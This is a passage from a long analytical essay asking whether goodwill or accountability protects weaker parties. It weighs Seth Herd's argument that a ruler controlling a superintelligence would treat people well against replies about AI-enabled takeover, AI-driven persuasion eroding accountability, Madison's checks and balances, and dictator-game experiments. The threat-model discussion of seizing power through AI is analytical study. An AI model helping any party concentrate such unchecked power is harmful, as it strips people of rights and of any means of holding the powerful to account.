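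Herd's two ranges leave no room for outcomes between good and very bad. He argues that mediocre outcomes are unlikely to last, since a ruler with centuries to think would probably get bored of them. But a world where everyone is comfortable and nobody has rights would have to count as one or the other, and it could easily count as good. Even the risk he accepts is large by the standard of ensuring fair treatment, and it would accumulate with each new ruler, as the farmers' 1% risk did with each year.

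cousin_it doubted that fear and rivalry explain so much. King Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, and cousin_it concluded that abuse depends mostly on how large the gap in power is. Herd's explanation is that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence could have all the rubber in the world without forcing anyone to collect it. That is a fair reply, but it means that abundance has to do much of the work that Herd gives to security.

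### What cheap generosity would buy

Herd thinks a ruler this rich could make everyone else wealthier than past kings with a single order, and would hardly notice the cost. We can work out roughly when that would be true. Suppose the ruler has a yearly income W and gives away G of it, and that all strangers together count for 1% as much as the ruler. Suppose also that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, that strangers have no other income, and that 8 billion of them share the gift equally. The ruler then chooses the G that makes

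ln(W − G) + 0.01 ln(G)

as large as possible. The answer is G = 0.01W/1.01, or about 0.99% of the ruler's income.

| Ruler's yearly income | Given away | Each stranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $9.9 billion | $1.24 |
| $100 trillion | $990 billion | $124 |
| $10,000 trillion | $99 trillion | $12,400 |
| $1 million trillion | $9,900 trillion | $1.24 million |

A ruler in the second row takes in nearly as much as the world economy produced in the mid-2020s, and everyone else lives on about 34 cents a day. In the last row everyone is a millionaire. The ruler is equally kind in every row, giving away the same proportion. This supports Herd's main point, since a small amount of goodwill would help everyone else a great deal.

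The result depends on what "1%" means, though. If each stranger counted for 1%, the strangers would together outweigh the ruler by 80 million to one. The ruler would give away almost everything and be only 100 times richer than anyone else. Hardly anyone behaves like that, so the first reading is closer to average human ethics, and even that may overstate how much people care about strangers. Barnett says people spend more than 0.01% of GDP on preserving wild animal species. If strangers counted for 0.01%, the $12,400 in the third row would become about $125.

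The assumption about satisfaction matters even more. Herd is probably right that, for most pleasures, one person can't enjoy many galaxies alone. But if every extra dollar is worth as much to the ruler as the last one, the ruler will always prefer to keep it, and strangers will get nothing however rich the ruler becomes. The AI that searches for primes values resources this way, and so could a person who wanted to fill the universe with monuments or was competing with another ruler. cousin_it argued that competition can use up any amount of resources, so rulers who spend theirs on ordinary people will lose to rulers who don't. Herd thinks such a contest would be fairly brief, and that even while it lasted, 1% of a rapidly growing economy would give people more than they have ever had.

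cousin_it also pointed out that the ruler might not choose us. Someone with that much power could create new creatures and like them better. If the ruler made 792 billion of them and shared the gift equally, each person's share would fall to a hundredth of the figure in the table.

### Whether the ruler would improve

Herd goes further and claims that secure power "probably purifies" the person who holds it. He thinks people's character depends heavily on their circumstances, and that threats and competition bring out the worst in them. Without these pressures, a ruler could spend centuries reflecting, listening to critics and asking an honest adviser whether the critics were right. Herd expects most people to end up wanting everyone to be free and happy, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. No one has ever held power this secure, so he argues from psychology and admits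 that the support is indirect. Another difficulty is that, on Herd's own view, competing for power makes people worse, so whoever won it that way would start out with a worse character.

One commenter on the debate thought comfort would more likely make the ruler complacent. The commenter argued that moral progress often comes from hardship and unpleasant feelings, and that people with plenty of distractions tend to put it off. The commenter asked readers to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and matures only if they ask to, and few people would expect that child to become a wise ruler.

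The same commenter suspected Herd of assuming that the ruler has some small chance each day of asking for moral advice, and so will ask eventually. At a made-up rate of 0.1% a day, the ruler would have about a 97% chance of asking within ten years. But the ruler might first ask for something that makes the question unlikely ever to come up, such as a change to their own mind that removes all doubt. If the chance of that is 0.3% a day, also a made-up rate, the request for advice comes first only a quarter of the time (0.1/(0.1 + 0.3)), however many years pass. Unlimited time therefore doesn't guarantee improvement when some choices are hard to undo.

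Herd replied that his argument didn't need the ruler's values to change, because an average person with slightly more goodwill than ill will would tell the superintelligence to make life better for people. This argument is simpler and better, but if the ruler's values never improve, the outcome depends entirely on the values they started with, including any prejudices.

A good adviser might correct some of those prejudices. But as the commenter noted, an adviser could as easily lead the ruler to Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology as to Herd's preferred philosophy, depending on how its makers built it. cousin_it expected rulers to insist on an AI that agrees with them, because they have always preferred yes-men. Herd thinks that a capable superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if asked, and that the ruler would remember asking, which makes this self-deception harder than the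 usual kind. He concedes, though, that people avoid those who raise painful questions, so rulers could end up asking for flattery.

Another commenter observed that many people today worry constantly about what others think of them even though they are physically safe, so a dictator might want to control culture and opinion. Herd agreed that people would still care about status, but he thought this much less dangerous than the fear of torture and expected rulers to win approval mostly by improving people's lives. He added that a ruler could instead have the superintelligence engineer everyone to admire the ruler, and that this need not be very harmful in itself, though he doubted many rulers would want such admiration. But people whose ruler has rewritten their opinions have lost an important part of their liberty, even if their lives are pleasant.

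### Humane or fair

Herd mostly predicts humane treatment. He expects people under such a ruler to be safe and rich, and he thinks a basically good ruler would probably allow free speech. But he sets aside whether denying people an equal share of the galaxy's resources would be mistreatment. The arithmetic of generosity also leaves this out, because the ruler starts out owning everything and whatever other people receive counts as a gift. Goodwill can also lead a ruler to override people for their own good, like the spaceship crew in Ridge's thought experiment. cousin_it's examples are a ruler who forces gay people into conversion therapy and one who tries to create a New Soviet Man.

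Barnett's position is closer to fair treatment, because law gives the weaker party claims it can enforce. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025), he argues that protecting AI systems from harm would not be enough. He thinks their well-being, like that of human adults, is secured by liberty backed by legal rights. By that standard, Herd's prosperous subjects would lack an important safeguard.

But people might lose much of their say over the law in Barnett's future too. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people lose much of their share of wealth and decision-making to AI systems, without violence and without losing all their rights. Salib and Goldstein give some reason to think that rights can survive without political power. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote in many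 elections, and few governments tax such groups into ruin, because the governments would lose the benefits of dealing with them. That reason holds only while the benefits last, and Herd's ruler would have no such benefits to lose. A court could then protect people only if the ruler chose to obey it.

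## The view that only accountability secures fair treatment

A long political tradition starts from the problem of a ruler who can ignore the courts. Its proponents want someone to be able to hold the ruler to account, rather than expecting the weak to become strong or relying on the strong to be good.

James Madison made the best-known case for such checks in *Federalist, no. 51*, in February 1788, while Americans were deciding whether to adopt the Constitution. He wrote that people would need no government if they were angels, and no controls on their government if angels ran it. Since people would run the government, voters had to control it, but he thought experience had shown that voting was not enough. So he wanted to divide power among departments and give the members of each both the legal means and a selfish reason to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition,"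 he wrote. A president who wants to keep the powers of the office will fight a legislature that tries to take them, even if he cares nothing for the public. For this to work, each department should have as little say as possible over the appointment and pay of the others' members.

Like the equality view, Madison's plan relies on a balance of power, but only among the powerful, so ordinary citizens can stay weak. To help create that balance, Madison wanted to split the legislature in two, because he expected it to be the strongest branch.

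Madison also worried about majorities, which can rob a minority even when every department of government does its job. A hereditary ruler might protect the minority, but might as easily side with the majority or turn on both. Madison preferred a large republic, with so many different groups that most of them would seldom agree on an injustice. Suppose each group has a 30% chance of favouring a particular injustice, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of groups favours it is about 22% with three groups and 5% with fifteen. But if each group's chance is 60%, the chance of a majority rises from 65% with three groups to 79% with fifteen. A large republic therefore protects a minority from prejudices that most groups don't share, but makes it more vulnerable to those that most do. Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he was defending left slavery in place.

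### What Acton was arguing about

The most famous sentence in this tradition comes from a dispute between Lord Acton, a liberal Catholic, and Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who had written a history of the papacy. In April 1887, in *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, they disagreed about whether historians should presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton could not understand how Creighton could call the later medieval papacy tolerant when popes had built a legal system for persecuting heretics. He complained that people would hang an obscure assassin but excuse Elizabeth I, who, if the reports were true, had asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots.

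Acton thought that any presumption should count against the powerful, and should grow with their power. Because no court had tried them, historians had to judge them. His next sentence was "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." In context, it supports a rule about the burden of proof. Acton knew of many bad rulers, but he had no comparison with ordinary people in the same position. His remedy, a verdict after death, restrains only rulers who care about their reputation, and he conceded in one of the maxims he sent Creighton that history provides no penalties for wrong.

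Creighton replied that people in power almost always have lower morals than most people, though they usually cannot sink below a certain point with impunity. He wondered whether modern tolerance was a virtue or only the result of an "equilibrium of parties". He also remarked that people at the time had generally approved of the Inquisition. If he was right, making the popes answer to the public would have done little for heretics. Accountability helps a weaker party only when the people who can impose the penalty object to that party's mistreatment.

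### Why a kind master still dominates

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for wanting checks even on good people. Pettit revived the ancient Roman idea that a free person has no master. A slave whose master allows almost anything is still a slave, because the slave acts by permission. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to. The worker can speak only while the employer stays willing. Another of Pettit's examples comes from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has legal power over his wife, Nora. Even if he wished her nothing but good and regretted having that power, he would still dominate her.

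Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, suggest that people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without having reason to fear what the other could do to them. This doesn't always require a law. Pettit accepts that the prospect of ostracism may visibly restrain a rich neighbour, which brings him fairly close to Barnett, who expects norms to bind the powerful. But both are then relying on a penalty, and Pettit would not consider the neighbour's kindness enough on its own.

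His argument bears directly on the word "ensure". The chance of mistreatment is the chance that the stronger party wants to mistreat the weaker one, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it wants to. Goodwill lowers the first number and accountability mainly lowers the second. With invented numbers:

| Stronger party | Chance of ill will in a year | Chance that ill will leads to harm | Chance of harm |
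|---|---|---|---|
| Kind master | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Official under a court | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Kind master's harsh successor | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Official's harsh successor | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

The risk is the same in the first two rows, so a good year alone gives no reason to prefer the court. The risks differ when the stronger party's wishes change. Lovett and Pettit want protection to make harm as unlikely as possible whatever the stronger party comes to want, which is close to what "ensure" means. Their standard therefore takes probability into account, although critics sometimes accuse Pettit of ignoring it.

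In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that domination is a single problem. He calls it an unstable mixture of two worries, one about being safe from invasion and the other about ranking below someone. If a master's kindness were certain, only the worry about rank would remain. This criticism of the theory is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance in practice, because a slave cannot know how a master will feel in the future. A slave could more easily find out whether a court exists and whether it has ever ruled against a master.

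### The wish to dominate

Seth Herd's case for secure power assumes that once a ruler is rich and safe, even a little goodwill is enough to help others a great deal. In another LessWrong thread in 2026, cousin_it pointed out that powerful people also have some urge to dominate others, and that great power lets them act on this urge as well as on their charity. cousin_it expected some of the powerless to live in pleasant charity zones, and many others in zones run by someone less nice.

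The arithmetic of generosity changes if we add this urge. Suppose the ruler gives it the same 1% weight as the welfare of strangers, and spends D on dominating people as well as G on gifts. The ruler then makes

ln(W − G − D) + 0.01 ln(G) + 0.01 ln(D)

as large as possible, which means spending about 0.98% of income on each. With an income of $10,000 trillion, that comes to $98 trillion for gifts, or about $12,250 per person, and another $98 trillion for domination. If it costs $50,000 a year to keep one person under close control, the ruler can afford to control almost 2 billion people. Greater wealth increases both budgets.

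A ruler who wants rubber, as King Leopold did, could get it from machines. But a ruler who wishes to dominate wants real people to submit, and no machine can replace them. Such a ruler might settle for simulated victims, but only if the ruler didn't care whether they were real. In the model of the band and the farmers, abundance reduces g but does not change b.

cousin_it gave no evidence about how common or strong the urge is, and it may be easy to satisfy. A ruler who enjoys bullying could perhaps get enough of it from a household staff. Herd would add that most people wish others more good than ill. But this compares totals. Someone can feel mild goodwill towards billions of people and still enjoy tormenting a few, and those few have no less of a claim to fair treatment because everyone else is comfortable.

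### Who wins power

Rulers may also differ from other people before they take office. Acton wrote that great men are almost always bad men, and treated corruption by authority as an additional problem. If 1% of people are malevolent and each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to win power, about 9% of rulers will be malevolent. If they are fifty times as likely, about a third will be. People could then be quite ethical on average even if their rulers were not.

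Herd agrees that viciousness often helps people gain power, but says that people who seem trustworthy and cooperative also gain it because they can win broad support. That is true of many leaders, though someone can seem trustworthy without being so.

The computer scientist Wei Dai thought it unclear whether someone who used AI to take over the world would have worse values than the average person. Dai was answering the argument that a global dictator would probably have poor values because the struggle for power favours manipulative and sadistic people. Dai replied that an AI-enabled takeover might require less political manoeuvring and less desire to dominate, and more technical foresight and a better understanding of the stakes. This weakens the argument in that one case, but it gives little reason to rely on goodwill, because Dai also has a rather low opinion of the average person's values.

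Dai also fears that AI systems built to persuade will replace public debate, which has been one way of correcting the powerful, even if power stays dispersed. This would weaken accountability too, because voters are unlikely to dismiss a government that can manufacture their opinions, even if they still have the legal right to do so.

### Who guards the guardians

If a court restrains the ruler, something has to restrain the court. *Does the Kantian state dominate?* (Gregory, 2023) shows why dividing power may not solve this problem. Three masters own equal shares in a slave and may interfere with him only when all three agree. This might prevent some cruelty, but together they can still do what they like to him. Gregory also discusses an example from the philosopher Rainer Forst, in which a machine, perhaps an AI, makes laws purely for the public good and nobody may question them. Gregory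 thinks this machine would still dominate people.

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the state dominates the people unless they can combine against it, but that people who can do that can also combine against any one of their neighbours. Simpson imagines a Dalit, a member of the castes that others treated as untouchable, drawing water from a village well in India. Within living memory, upper-caste villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose every villager has since come to reject caste. The Dalit no longer thinks about the danger, but only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit's theory doesn't count convictions as protection. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

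In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny makes a similar objection, which Pettit quotes and answers. Kolodny argues that a people able to check the state would dominate each citizen as surely as a master would. The people wouldn't have to attack anyone themselves, he says, because they could stop restraining the state and let it attack.

Pettit replies that a group that might form is different from one that can already act. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would join in the abuse, but not if each dislikes the newcomer without knowing that the others do too. A democratic people, he says, has ready plans for voting, protesting and suing the government, but no plan for picking on one citizen. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together, and they have no joint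 plan for abandoning the rules.

Pettit is right that combining against someone takes work, and scattered enemies are less dangerous than organized ones. But his reply is more convincing when the target is a lone individual than when it is an unpopular group. A majority can organize against a minority through an ordinary election, by voting for a candidate who promises to persecute it. A village mob needs hardly any organization. The Dalit is safer if a court outside the village can punish the attackers, but someone on that court has to care enough to do it.

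Simpson is right that the chain of checks ends in someone's dispositions. But a judge usually needs much less conscience than a ruler, so this does not take us all the way back to the goodwill view. The band in the valley gains 10 by taking the grain, and a conscience worth 2 cannot stop it. A judge with the same conscience gains nothing from the robbery and will rule against it unless the band pays more than 2. If there is only one judge, the band can pay slightly more than 2 and keep nearly 8. If it has to win over twelve jurors, it must pay more than 24, which is more than the grain is worth. Twelve people of ordinary honesty can therefore protect the farmers, even though each of them would have taken the grain in the band's position.

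The arithmetic fails if the jurors despise the farmers, since they will then acquit the band without a bribe. It also fails if the band can frighten the jurors, because threats may be cheaper than bribes. Someone must be strong enough to protect the court and carry out its sentence. If one party is stronger than all the others combined, no arrangement of judges can hold it to account without its consent.

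### When rivals make each other cruel

Herd draws almost the opposite lesson from history, since he blames much of the cruelty of past rulers on their fear of rivals. If he is right, Madison's remedy of setting ambitious people against each other might produce the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

How a ruler treats the opposition depends heavily on what happens to rulers who lose power. Suppose a ruler has a 30% chance of losing power and can reduce it to 10% by crushing the opposition. If losing means a dull retirement, a harm of 5 to the ruler, the crackdown is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, and a moral aversion of 2 is enough to prevent it. If losing means death, a harm of 100, the crackdown is worth 20, and the same aversion is too weak. Fear of losing office therefore has a different effect from fear of a penalty for abuse. A ruler can avoid the penalty by behaving well, but good behaviour doesn't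 protect a ruler whose enemies will kill the loser anyway.

This reply answers only part of Herd's objection. Rulers who have committed crimes face punishment after leaving office, so they have a strong reason never to leave. Offering them amnesty makes it easier for them to leave but weakens the threat of punishment for the next ruler.

Herd's account also leaves out a drawback of security. Madison argued that even strong individuals accept a government that protects the weak, because they are uncertain of their own position. A ruler with nothing to fear lacks that reason to accept limits. Removing every rival would end the ruler's fear but also remove anyone who could object on behalf of the ruled.

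### What the view predicts

The goodwill view predicts that most people will treat a weaker party about as well in private as in public. The accountability view predicts that the same people will treat it worse when exposure and punishment become unlikely. On this second view, murder should increase only slightly, because most people would refuse to commit it anyway, while underpayment, neglect and the seizure of property should increase more.

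The two views also disagree about what would help. Herd expects abuse to fall as fear and scarcity disappear, but on the accountability view, a ruler who becomes richer and safer will not reliably become fairer. The accountability view implies that an inspector who can impose fines should improve the treatment of prisoners, even if the guards' characters stay the same and the prisoners remain powerless. Neither Herd nor the equality view would predict this improvement, unless the equality view counted the inspector's power as the prisoners' own.

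Finally, if the accountability view is right, a ruler who answers to one group but not another should treat the two differently. Leopold II's treatment of Belgians and Congolese fits this prediction, but he also had more to gain in the Congo. A better test would keep the gain the same and change only whether anyone could punish the stronger party. If ordinary people still respected the weaker party's claims when nobody could punish them, the accountability view would be wrong about them.

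## What people do when the other side cannot retaliate

Economists have come close to testing this by comparing two games. In the dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum of money and the recipient has no say. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the proposed split, which leaves both with nothing. The two people usually play once and never learn each other's names, so a dictator cannot be punished and needs nothing from the recipient. Whatever dictators give must come from conscience or from some effect of being in an experiment.

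Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, had students divide $5 or $10, either as proposers, whose offers could be refused, or as dictators, whose decisions were final. When the money was real, proposers offered more than dictators gave, so fairness alone can't explain their offers. Most dictators still gave something. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, report that in the $10 version of this experiment 79% of dictators gave some money and 20% gave half. The most common gift was $3.

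Later experiments gave similar results. Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) pooled more than a hundred studies and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything. In a 2004 review of ultimatum games, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found an average offer of 40%. Very roughly, then, people give 28% of the money when the recipient cannot refuse, and the power to refuse adds another 12 percentage points.

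Several things change the figure. Engel found that dictators give more to recipients who seem deserving and less when they have earned the money themselves, and that students give less than other people. Larger sums tend to reduce the proportion given, although Forsythe and colleagues saw no change between $5 and $10. The difference between the sexes is small. Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020), in *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, combined about 15,000 individual decisions and found that women give 4 percentage points more. (Human dictators are less even-handed than the language models that Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested, which mostly split the money equally.)

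### Who is watching

The experimenter in these early studies could see what each dictator gave. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that some dictators gave because they did not want the experimenter to think they were greedy. So they designed a version in which nobody, including the experimenter, could find out what each dictator gave.

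Each of 14 dictators took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve of the envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held only slips. The dictator kept any ten items and left ten in the envelope, so the returned envelopes all felt equally thick. A recipient who found only paper couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept the money or never had any. Across three sessions, 36 dictators had money to divide, and two-thirds of them gave nothing. Two (about 6%) gave half, compared with 20% in the $10 game of Forsythe and colleagues.

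A sense of having earned the position had nearly as strong an effect. In another version, students took a current events quiz, and high scorers read that they had earned the right to be sellers, who could set any price, which the buyer had to pay. They gave significantly less than sellers who got the role by chance, and the amount they gave did not differ significantly from what the secret dictators gave. The effect may matter outside the experiment, since many people with real power also believe that they earned it.

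Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games mostly reflects what people think others expect of them. Bolton and colleagues disagreed. They tested directly whether the experimenter's presence affected giving, found that it did not, and suggested that the results vary so much between studies because the written instructions differ. Neither explanation suggests that people's consciences work the same way in every situation.

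In an earlier experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick (1995), the first player chose between splitting $4 equally and keeping a larger share, which ranged from $2.20 to $3.80. The second player could refuse an unequal split, but only by giving up their own share, and the first player still kept theirs. Each player played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In the last five rounds, every first player took the larger share every time, even when an equal split would have cost them only 20 cents.

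Bolton and colleagues explain that dictators decide how much to give over the whole session rather than in each game. The unequal splits left the second player an average of $1 out of $4, so a dictator who always took the larger share still gave away 25% over the session, close to the usual gift. That may have seemed decent to the dictator, but it did little for the partner in the round that paid 20 cents. Bolton and colleagues also found that dictators who divided a gift among several recipients made little effort to treat them equally.

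People in dictator games know that researchers are studying them, even when their choices are secret. *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving* (2013), by Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer, tested people who did not know they were being studied. At bus stops in Las Vegas, an actor gave people casino chips, saying he was hurrying to the airport and had no time to cash them, while a second actor stood nearby. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* reports that none of the 60 people who were unaware of the experiment gave the second actor any chips. The post warns against making too much of one study in one population. Keeping the chips was also hardly unfair, even if it was ungenerous, because the bystander had no particular claim to a share of a stranger's gift.

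### When dictators can take

In most dictator games, the worst a dictator can do is give nothing, but powerful people can usually do worse. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports an experiment in which both players received $5 and the dictator received another $5. When dictators could only give, 71% did so. In a second group, where dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, 35% gave. In a third group, where they could take up to $5, only 10% gave anything, and at least half took $4.50 or more.

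Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found a similar reversal and concluded that the usual gifts may be a product of the experiment. Engel's analysis found that the option to take had no significant effect, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann (2014) rechecked it and found that the option significantly reduced giving. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, a newer test at a Czech university, Abraham and Krčál (2026) gave dictators €15 and recipients €5.

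| Experiment | Gave when they could only give | Gave when they could also take |
|---|---|---|
| List, up to $1 | 71% | 35% |
| List, up to $5 | 71% | 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 74% | 34% |
| Abraham and Krčál, up to €3 | 64% | 42% |

The newest study found the smallest effect. With only 71 participants in the dictator role, the result falls just short of statistical significance.

If people cared a fixed amount about the recipient, adding an option they could ignore should not stop them from giving. List suggests that people judge what counts as selfish by the options available. A dictator who can only give looks completely selfish by giving nothing, but one who can also take can give nothing and still feel restrained. Abraham and Krčál found some support for this when they asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. Dictators who could only give thought recipients expected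 about €1, while those who could also take thought recipients expected to lose about 70 cents.

Conscience still had some effect. In Abraham and Krčál's taking game, only 32% of dictators took the full €3. But because that effect depends on the options available, a weaker party can place little reliance on it, especially if the stronger party chooses the options.

Abraham and Krčál also tested whether dictators would be kinder to people who had trusted them. In some groups, recipients could refuse to take part and keep their €5, so anyone who joined a game that allowed taking had knowingly risked a loss. Dictators took about as much from these volunteers as from recipients entered at random. Giving to volunteers fell less when taking became possible, from 50% to 43%, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the smaller drop.

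### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their conscience by not finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang had dictators choose between two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B paid each of them $5. Choosing B cost the dictator $1 and gave the recipient $4 more, and 74% chose it.

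Other dictators saw only their own payments. They knew that the recipient's payments might be as above or reversed, in which case option A would be better for both players. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't. Among dictators whose interests did conflict with the recipient's, the proportion who chose B fell to 37%.

Perhaps some of them didn't bother to click. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) therefore replaced the button with two folders, so that learning the recipient's payments took no more effort than not learning them. They also kept the choices secret from the experimenters. Fair choices fell from 78% when people knew the recipient's payments to 22% when they could choose not to know. The study was small, with 54 students including the recipients. The 78% almost matches the original 74%,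 so secrecy did not make people noticeably more selfish when fairness cost a dollar and they knew its effect.

The effect of ignorance is smaller across the whole literature. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than in experiments that supplied the information.

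Seth Herd argues that a very rich ruler would be generous because generosity would cost so little. The 74% who gave up a dollar support his argument, since most people do help when it is cheap and they can see the result. The problem for his argument is that a ruler can choose what to see, and an official who never asks how the labourers live can keep a clear conscience without spending anything on them.

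### Other people's property

Fair treatment, as defined here, mainly requires respect for claims that the other person already has. A dictator who keeps $10 that an experimenter has just handed over may not have wronged anyone, though sharing it would be kind. List's last experiment is more relevant because both sides had earned their money. Participants in both rooms sorted mail for a charity for half an hour, for which dictators earned $10 and recipients $5. The dictators could then give the recipients up to $5 or take up to $5 from them.

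Of 47 dictators, 13 took money, 31 neither took nor gave, and three gave some. So 72% took none of the recipient's earnings, though they could have done so without penalty, while most dictators in the windfall version took money. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments for the goodwill view. People seem to care much more about property when someone has worked for it.

However, the dictators had earned twice as much as the recipients for the same work. A recipient could reasonably have claimed equal pay, but only three dictators (6%) gave up any of their advantage. The dictators may have thought that the experimenter was responsible for the pay. Powerful people outside the laboratory can often say that they aren't responsible for pay either, because they seldom set the going wage. The dictators' consciences did far more to stop them from taking what recipients already had than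 to make them correct the unequal division.

A field experiment also supports the goodwill view. *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), by Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd, reports what happened to more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. In each trial, a research assistant handed a wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office, said they had found it on the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards with the owner's email address, a shopping list and a key. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

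Employees emailed the owners of about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing about $94. The rates there were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Neither economists nor members of the public had predicted that more money would raise the rate.

The employees did not know that anyone was studying them, so being in a study can't explain the result. Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain it either, since security cameras and the presence of other people made no clear difference. Cohn and colleagues think that employees cared about the owner and did not want to see themselves as thieves. When they tested the first motive by leaving out the key, which is valuable only to the owner, employees reported fewer wallets.

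A version of the earlier inequality shows why the result is surprising. Suppose an employee keeps a wallet when

m + e > c(m)

Someone who returns a lost wallet gives up the money inside and takes the trouble to contact the owner, while someone who keeps it feels guilty. If the guilt were the same for any amount, more money would mean fewer returns. Returns rose with the amount, so for a good many people guilt must have grown faster than the money. The reverse happened in List's windfall games, where nearly twice as many dictators took $5 when they could as took $1 when that was the limit. One likely reason is that the wallet's owner had a name, a shopping list and a missing key, while List's recipients were strangers who had just received the money from the experimenter.

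These figures are an inexact measure of honesty. Someone who failed to send an email may have been busy, and Yang and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in China in 2023, found that employees had kept many unreported wallets safe for the owner. Even so, more than a quarter of the owners who lost $94 heard nothing. The experiment also can't show how people would behave with a thousand or a million times that amount. Guilt may keep growing faster than temptation, or it may level off once people feel like thieves.

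### Insiders and outsiders

In most dictator games, the dictator knows nothing about the recipient, but outside the laboratory stronger and weaker parties often belong to different nations, religions or classes. In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined experiments on how people treat members of their own group and outsiders. In games like the dictator game, where the recipient can do nothing in return, people favoured their own group by 0.19 standard deviations. Bilén and colleagues equate the 4-point difference between men's and women's giving with 0.16 standard deviations. By the same conversion, people give almost 5 percentage points more to their own group, so a typical dictator might give 30% to a member of their own group and 25% to an outsider.

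Favouritism was more than twice as strong (0.42) in games where each side's result depended on what the other did. People may favour their own group partly because they expect its members to treat them well in return. Balliet and colleagues also concluded that people were mostly being extra kind to insiders rather than hostile to outsiders. The outsider gets the same money either way, but wanting insiders to do well is less dangerous than wanting outsiders to suffer.

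Many of these experiments used groups with no history, formed by asking people, for example, which of two painters they preferred. Real enemies might treat each other far worse. In a 2007 study, about a decade after the war in Bosnia, Sam Whitt and Rick Wilson tested this by asking people there to divide money with members of their own and other ethnic groups. People favoured their own group, but much less than Whitt and Wilson had expected, and the two described norms of fairness across ethnic lines as remarkably strong. But such norms can fail badly when armed leaders organize one group against another, as happened during the war.

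### One recipient, many dictators

Recipients in all these experiments lose a few dollars at worst. That is a weak temptation, so people may behave better than they would with a fortune at stake. But taking a few dollars also does little damage, and someone who would do it might never take a stranger's house. The experiments are most informative about small unfairness and provide very little evidence about killing or enslaving people. They also give participants power for only a few minutes, and holding power for years may change people.

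Subject to those limits, the last column shows how a weaker person would fare with ten power-holders like these, assuming that they act independently and that each has one opportunity.

| Fair act, with nothing to enforce it | Who did it | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Gave half of $10, in secret (Hoffman and colleagues) | 6% | under 0.01% |
| Gave half of $10, seen by the experimenter (Forsythe and colleagues) | 20% | under 0.01% |
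| Gave up $1 so that the recipient got $5 instead of $1 (Dana, Weber and Kuang) | 74% | 5% |
| The same, when they could avoid knowing | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Left the recipient's earnings alone (List) | 72% | 4% |
| Reported a wallet with $94 (Cohn and colleagues) | 72% | 4% |

Between about 6% and 74% of people acted fairly, depending on how much fairness cost them, whether they knew how their choice would affect the other person, and whether that person had a clear claim. Even at 74%, someone who depends on ten people will almost certainly meet at least one who acts unfairly.

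How much the differences between dictators matter depends on the harm they can do. If ten dictators each have $10 to divide, the recipient gets about $28 of the $100, based on Engel's average. The chance that all ten give nothing is only about 0.004%, so generous dictators make up for mean ones and the recipient gets a fairly steady income, though much less than half the money. If any of the ten could instead do something irreversible, such as burning down the recipient's house, the worst of them would matter most, because the kindness of the other nine could not make up for the loss.

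To protect people from irreversible harm, conscience has to be extremely reliable. Someone who faces 50 people with power over them has a 90% chance of escaping harm from all of them only if each is about 99.8% likely to refrain. People may well be that reliable about not burning down houses, but a dictator experiment with 50 subjects could not show it. Even if all 50 behaved perfectly, the true failure rate could easily be as high as 5%. Showing that the rate was below 0.2% would take about 1,500 subjects with no failures.

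A prejudice that the powerful share pushes all their decisions against the weaker group, whereas the good and bad choices of people who are selfish for unrelated reasons partly balance out. If a thousand employers each hold back 5 percentage points from members of a minority, the minority loses 5 points overall, and its members can't escape the loss by changing employers.

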